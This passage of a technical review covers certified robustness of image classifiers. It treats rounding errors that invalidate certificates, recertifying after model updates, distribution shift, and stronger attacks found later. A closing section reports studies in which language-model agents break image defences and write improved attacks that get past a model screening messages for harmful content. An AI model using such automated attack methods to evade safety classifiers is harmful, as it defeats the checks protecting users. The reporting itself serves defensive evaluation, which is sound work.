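In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether rounding also invalidates certificates for networks that nobody has tampered with. The certificates, for three image classifiers, came from a formally verified program using exact arithmetic. Murray searched for pairs of images that lie within the certified radius of each other but get different labels in float32. All three networks had such pairs, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The radii normally certified for these networks are 0.14 to 0.3, tens of thousands of times larger. At these normal radii, a search around every certified test image found no false certificate. The search could have missed some, but the rounding errors were tiny and most images passed the check by a comfortable margin.

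Murray then altered the weights so that very large numbers cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors behind in floating point. The altered digit classifier's accuracy was 98.33%, down from 98.40%, and the exact-arithmetic program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the search found an image within the certified radius that the classifier labels differently when run in float32. The search also refuted 204 certificates for the altered clothing classifier and 370, or 7.9%, for the altered CIFAR-10 classifier. These counts are minimums. The exact-arithmetic certifier cannot distinguish an altered network from an unaltered one, because the two are almost the same in exact arithmetic.

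The repair adds a term to the certification check. A Lipschitz certificate normally requires the lead of the top score, m, to exceed L × ε, where L limits how fast the lead can shrink and ε is the radius. A larger L cannot account for rounding, because a rounded score can jump by a fixed amount between two images that are almost identical. Murray's check instead requires

m > L × ε + E,

where E bounds the rounding error at the image itself plus the worst rounding error at any image within ε of it. The program calculates E from the sizes of the weights and the input. Before deployment, the operator can also run the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measure how large the intermediate values really are, which usually gives a smaller E.

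The cost is a loss of certified accuracy, since some images that pass the exact check fail the stricter one:

| Image benchmark (float32) | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST, clothing | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| EMNIST, characters in 62 classes | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
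| EMNIST, characters in 47 classes | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-10, colour photographs | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

E grows with the overall magnitude of the input, while L × ε grows with the radius. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values and a small certified radius, so E is about as large as L × ε. For the 62-class characters, E is about 8% of L × ε. This difference explains the heavy loss on CIFAR-10. Network size does not, because both networks have the same architecture.

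Murray's program rejected every false certificate that the searches found, and it certified nothing for the altered networks at the normal radii. Each certificate takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop. In 64-bit arithmetic, accounting for rounding error does not reduce certified accuracy. But in 16-bit arithmetic, the bound is so loose that the program certifies no images, which is a problem for cameras whose chips use short number formats to save power. Whole-number arithmetic might avoid this problem, since Szász and colleagues note that its rounding error can be bounded.

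The method so far covers fully connected networks with simple activations and assumes standard rounding, and the networks in the image tests are small. Merged operations and special-purpose chips remain future work, so the method does not yet address all of the gap that Szász and colleagues exposed. Verifying the program code directly would in principle cover all these details, but the tools are not ready. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 small programs containing neural network code, none with more than 170,000 weights. On average, the verifiers gave the right verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%.

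### What an update does to a certificate

Vendors change a network's weights in several ways. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, often as one of 256 levels, so that the network fits on a cheaper chip. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. Fine-tuning continues the training on new images, and retraining starts again from random weights. The old certificate lapses after any of these changes, and although the new network may be just as robust, someone has to show that it is.

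For some methods, it is simplest to certify again from scratch. Certifying Murray's CIFAR-10 network takes about 20 seconds for the calculation that depends only on the weights, then about 6 milliseconds per image, so the 10,000-image test set takes less than a minute and a half. PatchCleanser certifies an image only if every masked prediction is correct, so small changes to the model can remove many certificates. If quantization changed each of the 666 masked predictions per traffic sign with a probability of 0.1%, independently of the others, only about half of the certified images would keep their certificates. Real changes cluster on images whose predictions were already near the decision boundary, so the loss would probably be smaller, but a small drop in ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how many certificates are lost.

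Recertifying from scratch takes a lot of computation with randomized smoothing, since each certificate can take 100,000 runs of the network. After an update, a system that computes smoothing certificates live, frame by frame, uses the new weights for every new frame. But the update invalidates the certified accuracy that the operator quotes, because that figure was computed on the test set with the old weights.

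### Reusing a smoothing certificate

Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, found a way to reuse part of the old calculation. Let p be the proven lower bound on the winning label's share of the votes under the old network. Let z be an upper bound on the chance that the old and new networks give different labels to the same noisy copy of the image. The new network can take votes away from the winner only on copies where the two disagree, so the winner keeps a share of at least p − z. If that is above one half, the certified radius for the new smoothed classifier is

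R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p − z).

With σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and z = 0.01, the radius falls from about 1.16 to 1.03. The same z costs very different amounts at other values of p:

| Old vote share p | Radius before the update | Radius with z = 0.01 | Radius with z = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 | 1.15 | 0.67 |

The certified radius shrinks most when the vote is nearly unanimous, because Φ⁻¹ is steepest near 1. The algorithm therefore reuses the old result only when p is below a threshold, which Ugare and colleagues set at 0.99 for CIFAR-10 and 0.995 for ImageNet. Otherwise, it collects fresh votes from the new network. In the worked example, where p = 0.99, it would use the formula on ImageNet but sample again on CIFAR-10.

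To estimate z, the operator keeps the random seeds and the old network's predictions from the original certification. The new network then labels the same noisy copies, and the program counts how often the two networks disagree. This takes fewer samples than estimating p again, because disagreements are rare and a rare event's share takes fewer samples to estimate to the same precision. Estimating a share to within half a percentage point with 99% confidence takes 216,900 samples if the true share is 50%, but only 41,500 if it is 5%.

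Ugare and colleagues allow a 0.1% chance that the bound on p is wrong and another 0.1% for the bound on z, so the new certificate holds with at least 99.8% confidence. The two chances can be added whether or not the errors are related, so the program can use the same noisy copies for both estimates. For a fair comparison, they also allow the from-scratch method a 0.2% chance of error.

After conversion to 8-bit weights, the upper bound on how often the original and converted networks disagree (z) averaged between 0.6% and 1%, based on 1,000 noisy copies of each image. Much of that may be sampling uncertainty, because even if two networks agree on all 1,000 copies, the upper bound is still about 0.5% at 99% confidence and 0.7% at 99.9%.

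The largest speedup in the main experiment was 4.1-fold. Certifying 500 CIFAR-10 images for an 8-bit version of a 110-layer network took 0.71 hours, compared with 2.91 hours from scratch for the same average radius. On ImageNet the speedup was only 1.33-fold, from 53.9 hours to 40.6. Across three quantization formats and several noise levels, the average speedup ranged from 1.14-fold to 3.02-fold. The speedup grew with the noise level σ, because more noise makes the votes less unanimous and leaves more images below the threshold. None of these times include the original certification.

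Reuse stops helping when z is large. After pruning 20% of the weights of an ImageNet network, z averaged 7 to 9%. At two of the three noise levels, the incremental method ran at 0.87 times the speed of certifying from scratch, and at the third the two were equally fast. With z at 9%, every image whose old vote share was 59% or less loses its certificate, regardless of how the new network actually behaves. Reuse also loses its advantage when the operator can draw many samples. In a CIFAR-10 test, certifying from scratch gave larger radii once it used about three quarters of the original number of samples. Ugare and colleagues tested only quantization and pruning, and a network retrained from new random weights would probably disagree with the old one far more often.

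Suppose a camera's operator compares each new network with the one before, and z is 0.01 every time. After ten updates, the guaranteed vote share has fallen from 0.99 to 0.89, the radius has fallen from 1.16 to 0.61, and the chance of error has risen to 1.1%. Comparing every new network with the originally certified one keeps the chance of error at 0.2%, and changes that cancel out don't lower the guarantee. The stored seeds and predictions take up less than 2 megabytes in the largest experiment, so there is no good reason to discard them.

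The theorem also holds when the networks differ for reasons other than new weights. In the experiments, the 8-bit networks ran on an ordinary processor and the originals on a graphics processor, so z already included the effect of changing hardware. An operator could use the same count to transfer a smoothing certificate from a laboratory server to the camera's own chip. However, the theorem does not account for rounding in the noise itself.

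Verifiers that don't use sampling can also reuse earlier proofs. Ugare and colleagues cite several such methods but say that none scales to networks as large as those used for ImageNet.

### Limiting an update in advance

Another approach is to decide before the update which weights would be acceptable. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) compute a box around the current weights, which gives each weight its own permitted range. Every network inside the box meets a stated requirement. A weight of 0.50, for example, might be allowed to move between 0.48 and 0.55, and if training pushes it to 0.60, the method sets it back to 0.55. An update that ends inside the box needs no further check of that requirement, whatever data or training method produced it.

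The method finds the box by propagating ranges through the network, as a bound-propagating verifier does, but it varies the weights and keeps the image fixed. An optimiser enlarges the box as long as the worst network inside it still meets the requirement on a set of held-out images. Because those images are only a sample, the requirement needs a margin. With 10,000 images and 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

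The largest box can be less useful than a smaller one if it leaves room to change only weights that do not matter for a future task. In an experiment on handwritten digits, a network restricted to an ordinary box reached 20% accuracy on the next pair of digits. Accuracy rose to 73% when the method used a few examples of those digits to choose which weights to leave free.

So far, this is a promising template for robustness certificates. The experiments required only accuracy on an earlier task, with no attacker involved. A robustness version would have to let the pixels and the weights vary at the same time, which would make the ranges even wider. The ranges already widen with depth, so the early layers of a deep network can end up with almost no room to change. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, updates changed only the final layer. Unlike incremental smoothing, the box removes the check after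 each update, but it restricts what the update can learn. Incremental smoothing accepts any update but reduces the certified radius to account for it.

Operators can also limit which of a model's decisions an update may change. In *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026), the developer declares, before training, the region of inputs on which the model may change its decisions. The operator then runs the old and new models side by side on real traffic and counts the changed decisions outside that region. This doesn't require correct labels, and the statistical test remains valid even if the operator checks it continuously and stops once there is enough evidence.

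The experiments concern language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. When an update targeted one subject area or policy, only about 7 to 36% of the decisions it changed were inside the declared region. One medical update switched 7.7% of the decisions outside its region between right and wrong, but this appeared only as a 1.1-point gain in accuracy there. Adding a training term that ties the new model's decisions to the old one's on unlabelled questions reduced the spread. The operator could then certify a 5% limit from a few hundred to a few thousand samples.

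An image label is also a single decision, so the count should work for a sign classifier whose update is meant to affect only, say, roadworks signs. The count would not certify robustness, because an image's certified radius can shrink to zero while its label stays the same. Counting disagreements on noisy copies of the images would come closer, because z measures disagreement on those copies.

### Retraining and regressions on single images

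A new model can be more robust on average and still fail under attack on images where the old model held up. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, call these failures negative flips and found them in robust image classifiers after updates. They fine-tune the new model on adversarial examples while constraining it to stay robust on images for which no attack had worked before. This reduced the number of flips, but it preserves only robustness tested with attacks, so the new model still needs its own certificates.

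Retraining also changes the random seed, which was the only difference between the ten networks Le and Cao trained to classify digits. At the alteration size where certified robustness varied most, the root-mean-square difference between two of these networks picked at random was about 41 percentage points. At a slightly smaller size, where the networks were certifiably robust on 82% of the images on average, the standard deviation was still 22 points. For the networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation was between 5 and 12 points. Le and Cao compare these figures with the gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness. The largest gain was 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval.

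Part of the spread in scores may come from differences in how hard the networks are to verify rather than how robust they are. The verifier had five minutes per image, and an image counted as certified only if the verifier found a proof in that time. A network that is equally robust but harder to analyse would therefore score lower. For an operator who needs the proof, a lower score matters just as much whatever its cause.

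An obvious response is to train several networks and keep the best. Le and Cao object that this treats the random seed as a setting to tune, and that a seed that does well on one set of images may not do well on another. Their split of the test images supports this for the Mars pictures, but hardly for the digits. The objection is strongest against a paper that credits its method with the best network's score. An operator deploys one particular network and can legitimately choose it this way, provided that the operator measures the certified accuracy it quotes on fresh images that played no part in the choice.

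### Changes the customer does not see

All these methods assume that the operator knows about the update, but a company that rents a vision model through a vendor's online interface may not. The best historical record is *HAPI* (2022), for which Chen, Jin and colleagues collected more than 1.7 million predictions from commercial services of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and others between 2020 and 2022. The services covered image tagging, speech recognition and text analysis. Several became less accurate on particular benchmarks, and in some cases overall accuracy held steady while the kinds of errors changed. These results show that a model behind an unchanged interface can behave differently from one year to the next, although the dataset recorded ordinary accuracy, not robustness, and the services have changed again since.

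A customer can watch for such changes by sending the same stored images at intervals and comparing the labels. If 3,000 images drawn at random from normal traffic all get the same labels as before, the customer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of labels have changed on such traffic. A few differences could come from either new weights or different batching, which can change an image's label when its top two classes score almost equally. Usama and Qadir therefore measure how often the unchanged model disagrees with itself before they attribute differences to an update.

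A model can return the same labels on clean images even if its robustness has changed. A customer who smooths the vendor's classifier can get better evidence by resending stored noisy copies and estimating z from the returned labels, without access to the weights. At 1,000 copies per image, testing 500 images takes half a million paid queries. A contract requiring the vendor to announce each new version, or to keep the certified one available, would be cheaper.

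## Changes in scenes, weather and cameras

Certificates for a camera's test images remain valid when fog settles over a junction, but they don't cover the foggy images the camera now takes. The same model can have a much lower certified accuracy under distribution shift, when live images differ from the test images.

*Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (Qiao, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a smoothed classifier can lose certified robustness on new images. It may misclassify an image, in which case the radius counts as zero, or classify it correctly but with a smaller majority, which shrinks the radius.

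One experiment demonstrates the effect with a classifier that decides whether handwritten digits, coloured red or green, are below five. In training, the colour usually goes with the right answer, and in the test images it usually goes with the wrong one. Accuracy on the test images was 21%, while guessing would be right about half the time, so the classifier had evidently learned to go by the colour. The average certified radius was 0.07. On uncoloured digits, accuracy was 72% and the average certified radius was 0.37.

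### Kinds of distribution shift

A shift can change how images look, how often each class appears, or which answer is right. Most published measurements concern changes in how images look, such as those caused by fog.

Certified accuracy can fall when class frequencies change, even if every sign looks the same as before. The normally trained traffic-sign network that Saxena and colleagues tested behind PatchCleanser had certificates for none of the 651 speed-limit images and about 96 of the other 1,349, for an overall certified accuracy of 4.8%. If speed-limit signs made up two thirds of the images instead of one third, its certified accuracy would be 2.4%. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) notes that robust accuracy often varies greatly between classes, and that few researchers have studied this for certified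 robustness. An operator who records certified accuracy for each class can correct for new frequencies with a weighted average, without new certificates.

If a sign gets a new design but keeps its meaning, the network may or may not classify it correctly. If an existing design gets a new meaning, certified accuracy for that class drops to zero on the day of the change, and the remedy is to relabel the images and retrain the model.

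### Certified radii in simulated bad weather

Sun, Mehra and colleagues made the most direct measurements in *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*. They applied 15 simulated corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to standard test images and used randomized smoothing to certify predictions on the corrupted images. The table gives average certified radii for the basic training method of Cohen and colleagues, with wrong predictions counted as zero.

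| Test images | ImageNet (σ = 0.5) | CIFAR-10 (σ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.600 | 0.461 |
| Noise, pixelation, JPEG compression | 0.385 | 0.435 |
| Blur and elastic distortion | 0.228 | 0.353 |
| Fog, frost, snow, brightness, contrast | 0.155 | 0.301 |
| All 15 corruptions | 0.256 | 0.363 |

Weather and lighting changes reduced the ImageNet classifier's average certified radius by 74%, while noise and compression reduced it by 36%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to training on noisy images. Random noise varies from pixel to pixel, so the network learns to ignore fine-grained changes, but this does little to prepare it for fog, which changes broad areas of the image together. Models built to withstand corruptions stayed accurate on the same images, so the difficulty of the images alone doesn't explain the loss. Networks certified by interval bounds had the same weakness, so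 it is not limited to smoothing.

Better training raises the radii, but most of the gap remains. Sun and colleagues trained networks on images with random changes, from fine to broad in scale, and rewarded consistent predictions across the altered copies. On ImageNet, the average radius over all corruptions rose from 0.256 to 0.397. Most of this gain seems to come from the consistency reward, since a simpler version with the same reward but only ordinary noise reached 0.395. Both networks still lost nearly half of their original radius under corruption.

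### Robustness in unseen domains

In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) reached the more hopeful conclusion that tested and certified robustness both carry over to new kinds of images. They trained 50-layer networks on several domains and tested them on a domain left out of training. The domains in the PACS benchmark, for example, are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The training mixed clean and adversarial images, and the attacks could change each colour value by up to 2 levels out of 255. The results below are averages over four training runs, except for the last column, which divides robust accuracy by clean accuracy.

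| Benchmark | Clean accuracy, familiar → unseen | Accuracy under attack, familiar → unseen | Share of correct answers that survive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.8% → 75.3% | 76.0% → 56.7% | 82% → 75% |
| OfficeHome, everyday objects | 72.0% → 52.2% | 52.3% → 34.0% | 73% → 65% |
| VLCS, photographs from four collections | 79.7% → 69.2% | 58.8% → 47.1% | 74% → 68% |
| TerraIncognita, animals in camera traps | 71.6% → 27.5% | 52.9% → 4.0% | 74% → 14% |
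| Camelyon17, tissue from five hospitals | 95.3% → 91.4% | 83.3% → 61.0% | 87% → 67% |

In the first three benchmarks, most of the lost robustness comes from images that the network now misclassifies even without an attack. The answers it still gets right are almost as hard to overturn as before. On TerraIncognita, by contrast, the networks kept almost no robustness at an unseen site. This benchmark is the closest of the five to the junction camera because its domains are fixed cameras at different sites.

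To certify robustness, Alhamoud and colleagues used smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies per image. On PACS, the average certified radius against pixel changes fell by about 6% in unseen domains. This may not be comparable with the much larger losses in fog, because they describe their figure as an average over correctly classified images, which would leave out every image that the network misclassifies in the new domain. They also report that accuracy on single noisy copies, with σ = 0.5, fell from 86% to 69%, so an average that counted misclassified images as zero would probably have fallen by much more than 6%. At the unseen hospital, certified accuracy dropped four times as much as on PACS, which they call concerning.

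They also tested whether visual similarity could predict the loss of certified robustness. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a standard network extracts from two sets of images. A higher score means the sets are less similar. Photographs were the least similar to the other three PACS domains, with a score of 34.3. Yet certified robustness carried over best to photographs, and for shifts of position the average radius was larger there than in the familiar domains. Four domains are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but an operator could not rely on FID to decide whether a certified accuracy still holds.

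In a later and much larger study, *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) evaluated 706 models on variant datasets and on the 15 corruptions. For models trained against small changes to every pixel, accuracy under attack fell by an average of 18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 27 on ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 models trained against L2 attacks, it fell by 20. The CIFAR-10 model with the best original score dropped from 70.7% to 44.4%, losing more points but keeping a larger share of its tested robustness than a much weaker model, which dropped from 43.3% to 25.3%.

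These results conflict less than their summaries suggest. Alhamoud and colleagues call robustness general if much of it survives, and the hospital networks meet that standard, since networks without adversarial training scored about zero under attack. However, an operator who quotes the hospital networks' score of 83% needs to know that it fell to 61% at another hospital.

### Dirty lenses and replacement cameras

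Changes in the camera can also change the images. Dust and grease on a lens scatter light and reduce contrast. An ageing sensor can produce more noise and stuck pixels. A replacement camera or new processing software may change colour, sharpness, noise and compression at once. The available measurements come from software simulations of these effects rather than from cameras that aged in service, so they are only a rough guide.

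Simulated blur reduced the smoothed ImageNet classifier's average radius by 62%, and the group of corruptions that includes low contrast reduced it by 74%, compared with 36% for noise and compression. This suggests that a dirty or badly focused lens is a greater danger to smoothed classifiers than a noisy sensor. However, a single model can lose far more robustness than the average. Li, Wang and colleagues found that simulated Gaussian noise lowered tested robustness on CIFAR-10 by an average of 9 points across many models, but by 46 points for a model trained with a method called HAT.

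When a camera is due for replacement, the operator can measure the effect directly by running the old and new cameras side by side. Both record the same scenes, so the same labels apply to both sets of images. The operator can then certify each set and compare the results to find how much coverage is lost with the new camera.

A new lens can also affect premise 4. Suppose the operator certified the system against patches of up to 20 by 20 pixels, and a sticker covers 16 by 16. With a lens that has 1.5 times the magnification, the same sticker covers 24 by 24 pixels, which is outside the certified set. This doesn't happen if the software rescales every sign to a fixed size before classifying it.

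### Clean accuracy as a stand-in

Clean accuracy is easier to monitor than robust accuracy because measuring it requires labelled images but no attacks or certificates. In four of the five benchmarks that Alhamoud and colleagues used, it would have been quite a good proxy for robust accuracy, since clean accuracy and accuracy under attack fell by similar numbers of points. It would have been a very poor proxy at the unseen hospital, where clean accuracy fell by only 4 points, which might not have caused concern, while accuracy under attack fell by 22.

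Comparisons between models suggest that clean accuracy is a poor predictor of robustness after a shift. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that clean accuracy before a natural shift often predicts clean accuracy after it, but that this pattern does not extend to adversarial robustness. *Models Out of Line* (2022) found that no single measure, including original accuracy, predicts performance under every shift. Li, Wang and colleagues found no evident relation on CIFAR-10 between a model's original clean accuracy and its robustness after a shift, and only a weak one on ImageNet. Original robustness was a much better predictor, explaining over 90% of the variation between models for most shifts, though less for noise, fog and contrast.

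A drop in clean accuracy is therefore a good reason to measure robustness again, but steady clean accuracy is no evidence that robustness has held. If a system already smooths its live images, its operators can also track the average certified radius, which requires no labels. A falling average means the majorities are shrinking, but it doesn't reveal images on which the model is confidently wrong.

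### A guaranteed limit on lost accuracy

In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on how much accuracy a model can lose when its data shifts. They measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance, e, which is the smallest average distance between paired images when each old image is paired with a new image that has the same right answer. If the right answers have changed so that no such pairing exists, e is infinite.

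The model in the theorem adds normally distributed noise to each image once and classifies that single noisy copy, without a vote. Take two paired images that are a distance d apart. The two clouds of possible noisy copies overlap, and the probability of any given event can differ between the clouds by at most

erf(d / (2√2 σ)),

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as d grows. "The model answers correctly" is one such event, so the chance of a correct answer differs by at most this amount between the two images. The total loss of accuracy is an average over all the pairs. For positive distances the erf curve flattens as it rises, so the average of its values at many distances is never more than its value at the average distance. The loss of accuracy is therefore at most

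erf(e / (2√2 σ)).

With σ = 0.5 and e = 0.1, the loss is at most about 8 percentage points. The theorem holds for any shift of that size, including one caused by an attacker who changes some images a lot and others not at all. Computing the guarantee for a whole test distribution took about 25 seconds with 100,000 samples.

The theorem limits only the loss of ordinary accuracy. The loss of certified accuracy is also limited, because moving an image by d lowers its smoothing radius by at most d. If e is 0.05, at most 10% of images can have moved by more than 0.5, since otherwise the average distance would exceed 0.05. Every other image that had a radius of 1.0 still has at least 0.5. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 64% of their ImageNet images at radius 1.0, so after such a shift at least 54% would have a radius of 0.5, apart from sampling error, compared with 74% before the shift.

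Real changes are usually much larger than this. Most people would hardly notice if a 32 by 32 colour image were darkened uniformly by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this changes 3,072 values and moves the image by √3072 × 0.05, or about 2.8. If every image darkens this way, e is also 2.8, and with σ = 0.5 the theorem allows a loss of 99 points.

Measuring e from live images is also hard. Any two street photographs differ in thousands of pixels, so even two samples from an unchanged camera look far apart. The theorem is most useful if the operator knows exactly what changed, such as a new colour setting, and can apply the same change to the old images.

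### Measuring distance by the transformation

Kumar and colleagues handle some of these cases by measuring distance in a transformation's settings instead of in pixels. For colour shifts, three numbers control the red, green and blue channels, and raising one by 1 doubles its channel. The model randomises these three numbers instead of adding noise to every pixel, and the same formula applies.

For example, reducing the blue channel by 7% in every picture is a shift of 0.1 in these settings. With σ = 0.5, it can lower accuracy by at most 8 points. Measured in pixel values, the same change moves a 32 by 32 picture with middling blue values by about 1.1, and the limit would be roughly 72 points. Kumar and colleagues also cover changes in brightness and saturation, and for changes of hue they get a guarantee that doesn't weaken as the shift grows. They randomise the hue over the whole colour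 circle, so rotating the hues beforehand doesn't change the distribution of pictures the model receives. But the model can then no longer use hue, which a traffic-sign classifier may need.

*TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues) uses the same idea to certify individual images. In its experiments, an attacker who randomly varied the brightness by up to 40% reduced an ordinary ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%. Pixel distances are of little use against such changes, so each certificate covers a range of brightness, contrast, blur, position, rotation or scale. *TSS* certified 30.4% of ImageNet images for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way.

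These methods need a transformation that a few known numbers describe completely. Kumar and colleagues leave weather to future work. Fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, and raindrops on a lens blur only parts of the image, so no single brightness or contrast setting reproduces them. Recolouring an image of one street also can't turn it into an image of another. If no setting turns the old image into the new one, the distance between them is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Strictly, this applies even to a replacement camera that changes the colours in a known way but also adds a little noise.

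### Gradual and sudden decline

A small change in conditions can sharply reduce a vision system's accuracy, so an operator who measures robustness on clear days and in thick fog may not be able to infer how the system will perform in light fog or slightly thicker fog. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) found such drops in ordinary accuracy in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*. They added noise to handwritten digits in ten equal steps and trained small networks on clean digits and digits at the first step. The best of the conventionally trained networks averaged 77.8% accuracy at the fourth step, 47.7% at the fifth and 26.5% at the sixth. Larger networks stayed accurate through more steps and then declined in the same way, from 97.4% to 84.0% to 54.8%.

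Li, Hong and colleagues picked the three networks that did best at the fourth step, which exaggerates the drop a little. But this choice can hardly account for 30 points, and other training methods lost between 9 and 24 points at the same step with the small network. The researchers attribute the drop to the networks' reliance on small local details of the digits, which remain legible up to a certain noise level and then disappear.

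The theorem of Kumar and colleagues does not rule out such a collapse, because its guaranteed curve, though smooth, falls too steeply. Each step adds only 0.08 to the standard deviation of the noise, but over the 784 pixels of a digit this is a distance of about 2.2. For a model with σ = 0.5, the theorem would allow a loss of about 97 points in one step.

Li, Wang and colleagues found a straight-line relation between original and shifted robustness, but they compared many models under one fixed shift. An operator has one model and a shift that grows, so their finding doesn't support gradual decline either. Certified accuracy can also drop suddenly when the average radius barely changes. If most images have a radius just above 0.5, a slightly smaller majority on each is enough to push nearly all of them below 0.5, where they no longer count as certified at that radius.

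The digit experiments measured neither tested nor certified robustness, so they don't show where a certified system would fail. But they do show that interpolating between two measurements is unsafe. An operator who expects fog should certify images at several fog densities, including some thicker than forecast. Training on the thickest fog alone may not help, since Li, Hong and colleagues found that training on clean photographs together with very dark, noisy ones made networks worse on mildly dark photographs, and even on clean ones.

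## Attacks outside the certified set and attacks found later

After an operator has assessed a vision system, attackers can improve in two ways. They can search more effectively among the kinds of change that the operator tested or certified against, or they can use a kind that the operator left out. Better search threatens premise 5 because it can lower tested robustness at any time, but it cannot defeat a sound certificate inside its certified set. A new kind of change bypasses the certificate by breaking premise 4.

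Take one image that the model classifies correctly, and let d* be the size of the smallest change that makes the answer wrong. An attack that succeeds with a change of size d proves that d* is at most d, while a certified radius r proves that d* is at least r. The true value lies between them:

r ≤ d* ≤ d.

If the certified radius r is 0.5 and the best known attack needs a perturbation of size 0.9, a later attack may need only 0.7, but none will succeed at 0.4. The exception is randomized smoothing, whose certificates have a small chance of being wrong. Otherwise, an attack that succeeded at 0.4 would show that the proof or the program had been wrong from the start.

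The same reasoning applies to a whole test set. For the traffic-sign network with mask-aware training, better patches of the certified size could lower the tested accuracy from 85.7%, but never below the certified 60.0%.

### Better search against tested defences

Defences backed only by test results have mostly done badly against later attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial images, Athalye and colleagues got past seven of nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference, and Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined from 2018 to 2020.

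In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no tuning. They ran it on 49 published defences. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but one case. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight.

AutoAttack then became the standard test, but it has the same weakness as the tests it replaced. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a high score can mean a strong defence or a weak attack, and AutoAttack offers no way to tell which. They instead use attacks that look for the smallest change to each image that fools the network. They keep the smallest change found by any attack in a large pool, so adding an attack can only tighten the estimate of d*. Running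 the whole pool takes too long, so they also work out which attacks to run, and for how long, within a fixed number of passes through the network.

For L2 changes, a selection of attacks limited to 4,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack, which used up to 7,566, on 12 of 13 defences that were not used to choose the attacks. For attacks that limit the change to each colour value, the selections matched or beat AutoAttack on at most ten of the 13. Scionis and colleagues measure success against the best result from their own pool of attacks. Nobody knows how far that result is from the true d*, and only a certificate can limit the gap, because it gives a lower bound on d*.

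### AI agents that search for attacks

AI agents can now do some of this searching. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language-model agents, given a description of an image defence and its code, can produce adversarial images that beat it. The benchmark has 24 defences from a self-study course, written in deliberately simple code, and 51 implementations of defences from 46 research papers, with the untidy code that researchers published. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the defences from papers.

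Results on the exercises were a poor guide to results on real code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but 13% of the real defences, and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%. Carlini and colleagues caution that breaking a defence in the benchmark does not prove that the original defence is insecure, because they may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings for them.

These figures are out of date. Current agents could probably break well over 37%, although searches found no run of the benchmark with 2026 models. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a "step-change" over earlier models at developing software exploits in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. Breaking into software is a different task from fooling an image classifier, but both require an agent to understand unfamiliar code and write a working attack on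 it.

Most of the evidence that agents can improve attack algorithms comes from language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents received more than 30 published attacks on language models and repeatedly wrote, tested and revised new versions. Their best algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 test requests against a model that screens messages for harmful content, compared with 48% for the best existing algorithm. Most of the gains came from recombining and tuning known attacks, and new ideas were rare. *Claudini* suggests this may reflect how the experiment organised the agents' work rather than a limit on their ability.

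In the closest image study, *ARMOR* (Lee, Korgialas and colleagues, 2026), agents similarly tuned and blended three existing attacks, and this helped the attacks transfer between different types of network. On this evidence, automation has so far sped up the search among known kinds of change more than it has produced new kinds. An operator can run the same agents before an attacker does, and *Claudini* argues that this should be the minimum standard for evaluating a defence.

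### How a sticker compares with a certified radius

No search is needed to get outside a typical L2 certificate, because a very small sticker is enough. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels contains 75 colour values. If the attacker changes every one of them across the full range from 0 to 1, the image moves by

√75 ≈ 8.7.

The smoothing example with σ = 0.5 and a 99% vote gave a certified radius of about 1.16. This patch can move the image by up to 8.7, more than seven times that radius, if every original value is at one end of the range. On a mid-grey background, each value can change by at most 0.5, so the maximum distance is 4.3, still almost four times the radius. Changing a single pixel from black to white moves the image by √3, or about 1.7, which also exceeds the radius. To stay within 1.16 while changing all 75 of the patch's values equally, the attacker could change each by only about 34 of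 the 255 brightness levels.

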